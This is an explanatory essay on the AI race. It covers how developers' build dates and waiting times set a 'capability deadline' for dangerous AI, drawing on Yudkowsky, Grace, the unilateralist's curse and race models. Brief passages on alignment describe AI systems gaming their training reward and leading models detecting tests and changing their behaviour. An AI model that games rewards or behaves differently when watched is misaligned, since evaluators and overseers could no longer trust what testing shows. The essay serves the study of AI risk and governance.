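# The Least Cautious Developer and the Deadline for Safe AI

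## Why a date set by human choices looks fixed to each company and country

Companies in the United States and China are training increasingly capable AI systems, and many of the people who build them think a later system could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. People who share this fear usually describe the task as a race against a date, in which researchers have to learn how to make such a system safe before somebody builds one. That date depends on human choices, because a dangerous system will exist once some group has paid for the chips, written the software and chosen to run it, and that group could choose otherwise.

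A company considering whether to stop can say, often truthfully, that stopping would hardly move the date. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which described each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading developer, had already called the passage ahead "both turbulent and inevitable" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took him to be saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. Although Amodei's own company is helping to build the technology, "inevitable" may still be roughly accurate from his position.

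### Alignment and the capability deadline

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why this is hard in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Developers train a system by rewarding it for the right results, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and a capable system often finds an unintended way to earn it. Even when a system behaves exactly as intended in training, many different goals could have produced that behaviour, and the differences may show only in situations that training didn't cover. Testing is only a partial remedy, because the leading models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

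The *capability deadline* is the date on which some developer first builds an AI system able to cause a catastrophe if it is not aligned. Alignment research can go into that system if it succeeds before the deadline, but may come too late for anyone to use if it succeeds afterwards. The most important developers here are the *frontier developers*, the companies or state projects that build AI at or near the highest capability yet reached.

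Engineers in most fields can learn from failure. When a bridge falls, investigators find the cause, and the next bridge is better. In *AGI Ruin*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argued that this method fails at the deadline. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.) He granted that researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but argued that the first system strong enough to kill everyone has to be right on the "first critical try", because nobody would survive to correct a mistake. His standard of success was low: he would have accepted a powerful AGI with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expected them to have neither.

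Without intervention, developers will probably build dangerous AI before anyone has solved alignment. Rendall and colleagues point out that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI also warned of a rush to high capability before alignment is solved. The two ways to change this order are to finish the alignment work sooner or to build the dangerous system later.

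### Yudkowsky's time limit

Yudkowsky had little hope of the second way, and the fourth item in his list of "lethalities" remains the classic statement of the view that no one can control the date. "GPUs are everywhere", he wrote, meaning the graphics processing chips used to train AI systems, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing the improvements. So over time, actors with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build the dangerous system. He guessed that two years after the leading actor could destroy the world, five others could too.

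Suppose the strongest actors all hold back together. The threshold for building the system keeps falling until weaker actors can reach it, and the first unscrupulous one to do so builds the system. Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the strong "just delays this time limit". He said the limit would lift only if progress in both hardware and software came to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth".

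The argument rests on three premises, some more secure than others. One is that hardware spreads. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, with none from the American supplier Nvidia. So controlling one country's chips does not keep every newcomer out. But Gul also describes the front of the field as a contest among three companies, which would be surprising if enough chips were available everywhere.

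The evidence is better for the premise that algorithms improve and the improvements spread. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by a matter of months. That figure does not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, on widely accessible hardware. If they are right, a shortage of chips would only delay superintelligence, much as Yudkowsky said.

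The remaining premise is that at least one actor able to build the system will refuse to stop. Yudkowsky's example in 2022 was Facebook AI Research, a laboratory at the company now called Meta. He described the laboratory's leaders as openly disdainful of talk about AGI safety. By July 2026 Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. His signature supports a request for tools to slow AI down, which is far from a promise to stop, and Mowshowitz found one leading company, Elon Musk's xAI, conspicuously missing from the list. Still, the 2022 hold-out's position depended on its managers' opinions, and within four years either the managers or their opinions had changed. But the premise requires only one hold-out, and there are many candidates. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, whose 2020 survey Rendall and colleagues cite, counted 72 AGI research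 programmes in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Yudkowsky concluded that if restraint cannot remove the deadline, building a weak and harmless system solves nothing, because somebody else will build a strong one, perhaps six months later. He argued that the first developer to align an AGI would therefore have to use it for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one. His example was burning all the GPUs in the world. He did not recommend this, but used it to show roughly how powerful the aligned system would have to be.

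### Grace's case that people choose the pace

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought her colleagues had reached this point too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observed that they would sooner design a machine that takes over the world safely than consider asking people not to build a dangerous one. She asked people to judge slowing AI down by the same standard of ambition they applied to aligning a superintelligence, though she did not claim that slowing it down would be easy.

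Grace's main evidence is a long list of valuable technologies that people could have pursued but mostly did not. In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own field. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of humans, though Grace thinks either would make them more competitive and knows of no explicit agreement among them to hold back. Neglect alone can also delay a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concluded that "people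 make real choices about technology", and that the economic forces against those choices are weaker than most people suppose.

This is good evidence against the idea that whatever is profitable must happen soon. It is weaker evidence about the capability deadline, because the deadline depends on when a technology first appears, while Grace's cases mostly measure how common a technology becomes. Editing the genes of human babies, one of her examples, has stayed very rare, and the person who did it in China went to prison. That counts as successful restraint, but it would have been a total failure if the first edited baby had been able to end the world. The money at stake also differs. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), put the share of the stock market that depends on enthusiasm for AI at roughly 40 per cent, a larger sum than ever depended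 on cloning.

Her argument is stronger against Yudkowsky's premises. Chips spread because firms make and sell them, and governments can regulate both activities. Algorithms spread because researchers publish them, but researchers can also withhold their work. In the 1940s, the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged for journals to hold back nuclear research that might have helped Germany. Even the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky named as the one exception would result from decisions people could make, though he thought they were unlikely to make them.

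The usual explanation for why an actor will not stop is the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because it avoids losing to a rival that races and beats a rival that holds back. So both race, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

Axios applied the label to the AI companies in the summer of 2026. Grace doubts that it fits, and uses simple arithmetic to show why. In her example, a player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. With no further risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other player holds back, building gains nine and holding back gains nothing. If the other player builds, building loses one and holding back loses ten. Grace then adds a chance that building, by either side, destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten. If that chance is one half, a player who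 builds alone loses one unit on average, because the even odds of gaining or losing ten cancel out and leave only the unit lost by building. A player who expects the other to hold back therefore does best to hold back too. A player who expects the other to build should still build, since that loses six on average and holding back loses ten. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will.

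With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does only if the chance of ruin is below 45 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, each side should do what the other does, and above 90 per cent neither should build, whatever the other does. Grace says she made the numbers up, so they don't indicate real thresholds. But the example shows that the pressure to race depends partly on how likely a developer thinks ruin is. A developer that thinks the danger is small faces a prisoner's dilemma, but if it comes to think the danger is larger, it may face a different game with the same rivals.

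### What is fixed for one and what is fixed for all

Suppose ten people share a secret. Each can truthfully say that his own silence will not keep it, because nine others know. But the secret comes out when the first of them talks, so the date depends only on the ten of them. The capability deadline works the same way. It arrives when the first developer able to build the dangerous system goes ahead. If one developer stops, the date stays about the same, unless that developer was well ahead of the rest. If all of them stop, the date is delayed for as long as none of them resumes.

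Yudkowsky and Grace can both be right because they ask different questions. Yudkowsky asks what one actor, or one group of strong actors, can achieve if the others' behaviour does not change. Grace asks what happens if the others change their behaviour too. Even if no developer could change the date by stopping alone, the date might change if they all stopped. Amodei's "inevitable" is defensible as a remark about what Anthropic could prevent by itself, but false as a remark about the whole industry. Anthropic's own decision to carry on is one reason the date looks fixed to everyone else.

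Grace complains that people in these discussions say "we" without asking whom they mean. Her example is the claim that the United States would willingly restrain its developers but cannot, because China would go ahead anyway. If that were true, she replies, China would be in an excellent position to reduce the danger, since the Americans would agree if it proposed that both slow down. One party may be able to remove an obstacle that stops another, and someone who wants the date to move can try to talk to either.

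Yudkowsky and Grace disagree over what a delay is worth. Yudkowsky treats it as postponing the same test. Grace supposes, for the sake of argument, that enormous efforts might gain only a couple of years, and thinks this could well be worth having, since alignment research continues in the meantime, relations between governments shift, and public opinion can turn quickly enough that one year of delay leads to several more. She also suspects that two years is too low a figure, because things held up by regulation or public distaste often stay held up for much longer. She guesses, admitting she has little evidence, that the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would be enough to get a decent slowdown. Who is right depends largely on how much longer the alignment work will take. A two-year delay would be long enough to finish it if it needs another eighteen months, but would change almost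 nothing if it needs another thirty years.

### The field in December 2026

The date depends on the choices of a few American developers and many Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from an American developer, with Chinese models some months behind. Gul names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three companies contending for the lead, and xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as the other American firms with substantial models. In China he finds dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and they compete as fiercely with one another as with the Americans. A Chinese developer that considered stopping could therefore point to even more rivals than an American one could. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public statements or actions that the Chinese state itself is racing towards superintelligence,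 though they warn that it may feel compelled to start if the belief in a race takes hold.

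## Finding whose decision sets the date

With so many developers at work, anyone who hopes to move the capability deadline needs to know whose decisions it depends on. Two quantities for each developer give a first answer. Its *build date* is the earliest date at which it could build the dangerous system, and its *holding time* is how long it would then wait for the sake of safety. Together they give the date on which that developer would go ahead. The world's date is the smallest of these sums:

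*world's date = the minimum, over all developers, of (build date + holding time)*

The rule illustrates how separate decisions combine and is not a forecast. Nobody outside a company knows its build date with any precision, and its managers may not know until the time comes how long they would wait.

### An example with three developers

In a hypothetical case with three developers, A could build the system 24 months from today but would wait another 18, so it would go ahead at month 42. B could build it at month 27 and would wait 6 months, so it would go ahead at month 33. C would not wait at all but could not build it until month 36. B therefore sets the date for the world, at month 33, even though A could build the system sooner and C is less cautious.

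| Who waits | A goes ahead | B goes ahead | C goes ahead | World's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 18 months, B 6, C 0 | 42 | 33 | 36 | 33 (set by B) |
| B waits 18 instead of 6 | 42 | 45 | 36 | 36 (set by C) |
| C waits 12 instead of 0 | 42 | 33 | 48 | 33 (set by B) |
| B waits 18 and C waits 12 | 42 | 45 | 48 | 42 (set by A) |

If the alignment work needs 40 months, only the last row leaves enough time. In the second row, B adds a year to its wait, but the world gains only three months because C goes ahead at month 36. A developer that delays alone can never gain more than the gap between its own date and the next one. In the third row, C delays by a year and the world gains nothing. Once B has agreed to wait 18 months, the same delay by C gains six months.

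A's wait affects the date even though A goes ahead last. If A stopped waiting, it would go ahead at month 24 and set the date itself. The first nine months of its wait therefore move the world's date from month 24 to month 33, and the other nine do nothing unless B and C wait longer too. A nineteenth month of waiting would also gain nothing, but A's managers would be badly wrong to conclude from this that they might as well go ahead.

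In the last row, B and C wait longer than the alignment work requires. To reach month 40, A has to wait 16 months, B 13 and C 4. A pause of equal length for everyone works badly because the developer furthest ahead has to wait longest. If each waited 12 months, A would go ahead at month 36, before the work was done.

Uncertainty about when B will go ahead makes the expected date earlier. Suppose B is equally likely to go ahead at month 27 or month 39, which still averages 33. If B is early, the world's date is 27. If B is late, C goes ahead at 36, so the world gets only three of B's six extra months. The expected date is therefore 31.5 instead of 33, although nobody has become less cautious on average.

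The example also assumes that the three developers do not affect one another. In practice, a developer's holding time may shrink when a rival hurries, and if one developer pauses, its staff and customers may move to the others.

### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

Economists would call extra time before the deadline a public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) define a public good as something everyone can use without leaving less for others. They expect companies to provide too little safety, because a company pays for its own precautions while most of the benefit goes to other people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, describes the same problem for any developer that slows down. C's position in the third row is worse, because C bears the losses from a year's delay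 and nobody benefits.

C gets so little for its sacrifice because of how contributions to this good combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways contributions can combine. In the *summation* case they add up, as with cuts in carbon emissions, where a tonne counts the same whoever saves it. In the *best-shot* case only the largest contribution counts. If several teams look for a vaccine and share what they find, everyone will use the best one. In the *weakest-link* case the smallest contribution fixes what everybody gets. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a correction to the earlier paper, Hirshleifer wrote this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is the amount available to all.

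A sea wall around an island is a weakest-link good if each landowner maintains one stretch of it. The sea comes in where the top of the wall is lowest, which depends on the height of both the ground and the wall. A developer's build date is like the height of its ground, and its holding time is like the height of its wall. A has low ground and a high wall, while C has fairly high ground and no wall. The sea comes in at B, which has a modest wall on ground only slightly higher than A's.

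C's year of waiting may be worth nothing, although people often reason about restraint as if it were a summation good, in which every bit helps. Whether a good is a summation good also affects who can provide it alone. Blomquist and colleagues mention the "privileged group", an actor with enough resources and enough to gain that it will supply a public good whatever others do. A rich state could play that part by funding safety research, but not by holding back, since no amount of waiting by A makes up for B's failure to wait.

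One encouraging feature of the weakest-link case is that theory predicts less free riding than in the other cases, because a landowner who neglects the lowest stretch floods his own house and cannot count on his neighbours to make up for it. Theory predicts the most free riding in the best-shot case, where everyone would like somebody else to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in the laboratory and strongly confirmed them in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

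But no landowner gains by building higher than the lowest stretch elsewhere, so a low wall all the way round can be as stable as a high one. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies contributors who each know only their own costs, and finds several stable outcomes even when the contributors start out alike. Even the best of these outcomes is inefficient. Which one people reach depends on what they expect of one another, as in Grace's assurance game.

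The laboratory result may not carry over to AI. Every landowner on the island wants to keep the sea out, but a developer that doubts the danger, or expects to make a fortune by being first, may not want the delay. New developers also keep arriving, while the number of landowners is fixed.

Publishing a safety method is nearer to the best-shot case. If ten groups look for a way to align a powerful system, all ten can use the first good method that anyone publishes. More research groups therefore help, whereas more developers able to build the system can only bring the deadline closer. Rendall and colleagues favour joint safety research partly because it would make whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. Such research can help even if nobody knows who that will be.

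It is *nearer* to best-shot but not a pure case, because a published method does no good until the developer that goes ahead first uses it. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, called such in-between cases "better shot" and "weaker link", with Hirshleifer's as the extremes. Publication can also do harm. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety measures also advance capabilities. Suppose a published method cuts the alignment work from 40 months to 35 but brings every build date forward by three months. In the original example, the world's date falls from month 33 to month 30, so the shortfall shrinks from seven months to five. The method is still worth publishing, but it would not be if it brought the build dates forward by six months.

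### The unilateralist's curse

Holding times can differ even among developers that want exactly the same thing, because each has to judge the danger for itself. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such differences in judgment alone can lead a well-meaning group into disaster. They imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth judges that the benefits are greater and sprays, which affects all of them. Their real cases include the release of European rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them, but it took only one, a grazier named Thomas Austin, who let out a dozen or two in 1859 in the belief that a few rabbits could do little harm.

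In their model, each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent. Each actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Suppose the project is in fact harmful, and let *p* be the chance that any one actor mistakes it for a good one. With *N* actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

Suppose several developers could each run a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that somebody runs it is 10 per cent with one developer, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten, even though no developer is less careful than before.

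Every actor in this model is unselfish and as likely to underestimate the project as to overestimate it. As the group grows, its average estimate gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines what happens, gets further from the truth. The opposite mistake, in which every developer rejects a safe system, becomes very unlikely. If each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of rejecting such a system, the chance that all five reject it is one in 100,000.

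Real developers also have investors and rivals, which gives them reasons to hope that a system is safe. This optimistic bias raises *p* itself. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas noted in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), the working paper behind the article, that such bias is a separate problem. It would be dangerous even with a single developer.

### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to do this, such as having the actors share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. The actors may still disagree afterwards, and sharing can be dangerous if the information is the hazard.

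An actor that cannot consult the others can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Its decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, so it should judge the project's probable value on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for one simple case, measuring value in units of the typical error. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four.

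They doubt that people can do such sums in practice, so they also suggest rules that people can follow without changing their beliefs, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". People can defer to existing laws and institutions, or hold a majority vote and abide by it. In the earlier example, where five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of error, at least three must err before a majority approves the dangerous system. The chance of that is under 1 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if each acts alone.

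Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means is biased towards going ahead. A vote among frontier AI developers, for example, would leave out everyone who judged such systems too dangerous to start building. One participant may also want a vote but intend to go ahead whatever the result, and that participant could easily set the date.

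*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests another arrangement, in which a diverse committee governs a powerful system and any member can order a shutdown. This reverses the unilateralist's curse. A dangerous system keeps running only if every member misjudges it, though one mistaken member can also stop a safe system. The arrangement requires rivals to govern the same system, but competing companies each have their own.

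### How independent are the errors?

The 41 per cent figure assumes that each developer errs independently, which real developers surely do not. They read the same research and hire one another's staff, and a model that can detect when it is being tested could mislead them all in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues conceded in their working paper that real actors are likely to have overlapping information.

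The curse is weaker when developers make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, gives an example with two agents that each err a fifth of the time. If one error is enough to cause a loss, a loss occurs 36 per cent of the time when the errors are independent, but only 20 per cent when the agents always err together. Likewise, five developers that always made the same mistakes would be no more dangerous than one, and the 41 per cent would fall to 10. The true figure is probably between the two.

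Shared errors reduce the curse, but they also weaken its best remedy, a majority vote. Voting works because the voters' mistakes cancel out, and they cannot cancel if everyone makes the same one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that when errors are correlated, a majority's error rate does not fall to zero however many voters there are. If the five developers always erred together, a vote would approve the dangerous system 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single developer would.

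Actors also draw conclusions from what others do. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, works out what would happen if they did so perfectly. Suppose you think a project is good, and nobody else has started it. If they all had the chance, they presumably think it is bad, and you are probably mistaken. But if everyone reasoned like this, nobody would ever act, and the others' inaction would tell you nothing. The solution is for each actor who likes the project to go ahead only some of the time.

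In the post's example, 15 actors each have a 75 per cent chance of judging a project correctly. An actor who likes the project but can't consult the others should take them into account by going ahead with a probability of only about 15 per cent. By the post's formulas, a harmful project then goes ahead about 43 per cent of the time. That is much less than the 99 per cent if everyone simply trusted their first impression, but far more than the roughly 2 per cent if they talked to each other and took a majority vote.

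The post cites evidence that firms bidding in federal auctions allow for the similar "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize. But frequent bidders can learn from overpaying, while a developer at the capability deadline may get no second attempt. A developer can also infer danger from others' inaction only if they could have acted. If A has built the system and declined to run it, B learns something about the danger, but C's inaction is no evidence because C has no system to run.

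Some critics think the unilateralist's curse does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit that much historical progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. Another forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds examples such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people already have too many reasons to conform.

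*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a better way to decide where the curse matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials can catch a mistake. The curse is dangerous where no such safeguard exists, and Armstrong names three such areas: rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought future AI belonged to all three. Several American states have since passed laws on frontier AI, so it may be slightly more regulated than he expected, but the case for caution doesn't depend only on weak regulation.

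### Looking at the wrong actor

Rendall and colleagues invoke the curse when they warn of "the least cautious actor determining the outcome". That actor does determine the outcome if every actor can build the system at the same time, but a different developer may determine it when build dates differ. In the example, C is the least cautious of the three developers, yet persuading C never to build anything would leave the date at month 33.

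The loudest developer is an equally poor guide. A chief executive who mocks talk of catastrophe gives some evidence that his company's holding time is short, but none about its build date. B might be a respected company that publishes its safety plans and sincerely intends to wait six months. Critics would mostly ignore it, even though the end of its six-month wait would set the date for everyone.

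It is easy to count actors that lack the means to build the most dangerous system. The 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects, but having a project is very different from being able to build such a system. If each actor independently had a 10 per cent chance of error, a disastrous launch would be almost certain with 72 actors, but 27 per cent likely with only the three companies that Gul names as contenders for the lead.

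Some developers who lack the means today also count, because they will acquire them later. Which ones count depends on how long a delay one wants. Holding the date until a given month requires restraint from every developer whose build date falls before that month, and from nobody else. In the example, holding it until month 35 requires restraint only from A and B, but holding it until month 40 also requires it from C. If Yudkowsky is right that the means keep spreading, the longer the delay, the more developers must hold back.

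## How a rival's haste changes a developer's caution

In the example of the three developers, B waited six months whatever A and C did. But how long a real developer waits depends partly on how long it expects others to wait. A company that sincerely plans to wait six months may wait only three if it hears that a rival is about to launch, and the rival may then shorten its own wait in response.

### A model of the race

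*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives the standard account of how this happens. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. The score corresponds to the date on which a developer goes ahead, which capability makes earlier and caution makes later.

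A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with caution. If µ is 5, the ablest team can be five points ahead of the weakest, while dropping all precautions gains a team only one point. If µ is close to zero, the teams are nearly equal in skill and the least careful one wins.

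Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, which they thought a fair description of AI research in 2013. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *s × e* to it, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

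*s = µ / (e × n)*

If µ is larger than *e × n*, every team chooses complete safety.

### Two teams, worked through

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and full enmity both begin with complete safety. Each wins half the time and always succeeds when it wins, so each has an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected value rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or 0.536. This gain leads the other team to cut its safety too, and they keep undercutting each other until both have a safety level of 0.5.

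Neither team gains by cutting safety further. A team that went down to 0.4 would again win 59.5 per cent of the time, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.238. If it went back up to 0.6 alone, its expected payoff would fall to 0.243. So both teams stay at a safety level that brings disaster half the time, and each expects half of what it did when both were careful.

With an enmity of one half, the same two teams never start cutting safety. A rival's success is now worth something to each team, so each expects a payoff of 0.75 if both are completely safe. A team that cut its own safety to 0.9 would lower its expected payoff to 0.738. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

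### What the teams know, and how many there are

The danger also depends on what the teams know about one another. For µ = 1, the formulas in the report give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity ½ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
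| Five teams, enmity ½ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it has little to lose from extra risk, and it cuts its precautions in case the others are weaker still. Those cuts bring the teams' scores closer together, so a small cut now overtakes more rivals, and the strong teams start cutting too. With two teams and full enmity, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. Even the most capable team possible chooses a level no higher than one half, which is what both teams would have chosen without knowing their capabilities.

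When everybody's capability is public, only the gap between the leader and the runner-up matters. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would go just below 0.3 and win. The leader is secure only at 0.2 or below, where the runner-up could not get ahead even if it took no precautions. This means that a leader that knows its rival is two months behind can spend about two months on precautions. At an enmity of one half, it can spend twice as long, because the runner-up would rather see a careful rival succeed than win recklessly. That is why full knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the rows with lower enmity.

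Developers that know little about one another race less hard, but they also have little reason to trust one another's promises, which makes it harder for them to reach an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can hinder trust.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. A team competing against four others is less likely to win than a team with one rival, so it loses less in expectation from a given increase in risk, while cutting safety improves its chances of winning by as much as before. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With µ = 5 and an enmity of one half, the chance of disaster then falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. If capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from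 about 10 to 22 per cent.

The model leaves out some things that would make real developers more careful and others that would make them less careful. Teams choose once and cannot respond as the race unfolds. Enmity cannot exceed 1, which excludes a state that would rather risk everyone's death than lose. A developer that thinks a disaster would kill everyone, including its own staff, should have an enmity well below 1, because very few commercial defeats are that bad.

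### How much time rivalry takes away

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the effect of racing on three companies during a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they take 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and face a 4 per cent chance. Gan took the main inputs from a published scenario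 and presents them as illustrations.

Two forces lead the companies to depart from the common rule. Each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, and each hopes to win the market by arriving early. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083. A company that ignored the contest for the market would delay a month for a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest must account for the rest of their haste. The contest explains 65 per cent of the difference in the chance of catastrophe, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the forces. That figure deserves some suspicion because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, which attributes to the contest whatever the other force leaves unexplained.

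More surprisingly, if every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong and his co-authors found that a company has more reason to hurry when it learns how strong its rival is. The two results are compatible because a company that has everything its rival has can no longer lose the race. Real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late and companies keep some of their research private.

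### Developers that copy the winners

These models all assume that developers calculate their best strategy, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that they imitate whoever has done well, as people in a new industry often do. It uses evolutionary game theory, which follows a population of players over time to work out which strategies spread.

Developers race in pairs, and each race is *W* steps long. A safe developer pays a small cost at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, *v*. Each step brings a small benefit, which the two divide in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe developer loses all its gains with probability *p*, the risk of disaster. At each step, others may also discover that it is being unsafe, and it then loses that step's benefit. Some developers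 are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

If the prize is close, the small benefits hardly matter. Two unsafe developers share the prize after *W/v* steps, so they earn *v* times as much per step as two safe ones, but they keep it only with probability *1 − p*. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when

*p > 1 − 1/v*

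Whether safety spreads is a different matter, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. A safe one gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe one gets the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, *v* times as fast, if it escapes disaster. Safety spreads only when

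*p > 1 − 1/(3v)*

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety of their own accord. Between the two, they would all do better by being safe, but the unsafe strategy takes over. Below 33 per cent, the unsafe strategy spreads and developers also do best by following it. Han and his co-authors call this range the "innovation zone".

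The model treats a 30 per cent chance of disaster as acceptable because it includes only the developers' losses. They lose their winnings in a disaster, and a version with shared setbacks spreads the loss only among those in the race. This would be a poor guide to policy on catastrophic AI. If the disaster could kill everyone, safety would be the better choice for all at a far lower risk, but the developers' incentives would not change unless they counted those deaths. They would then race against the common interest over a much wider range of risk than 33 to 78 per cent.

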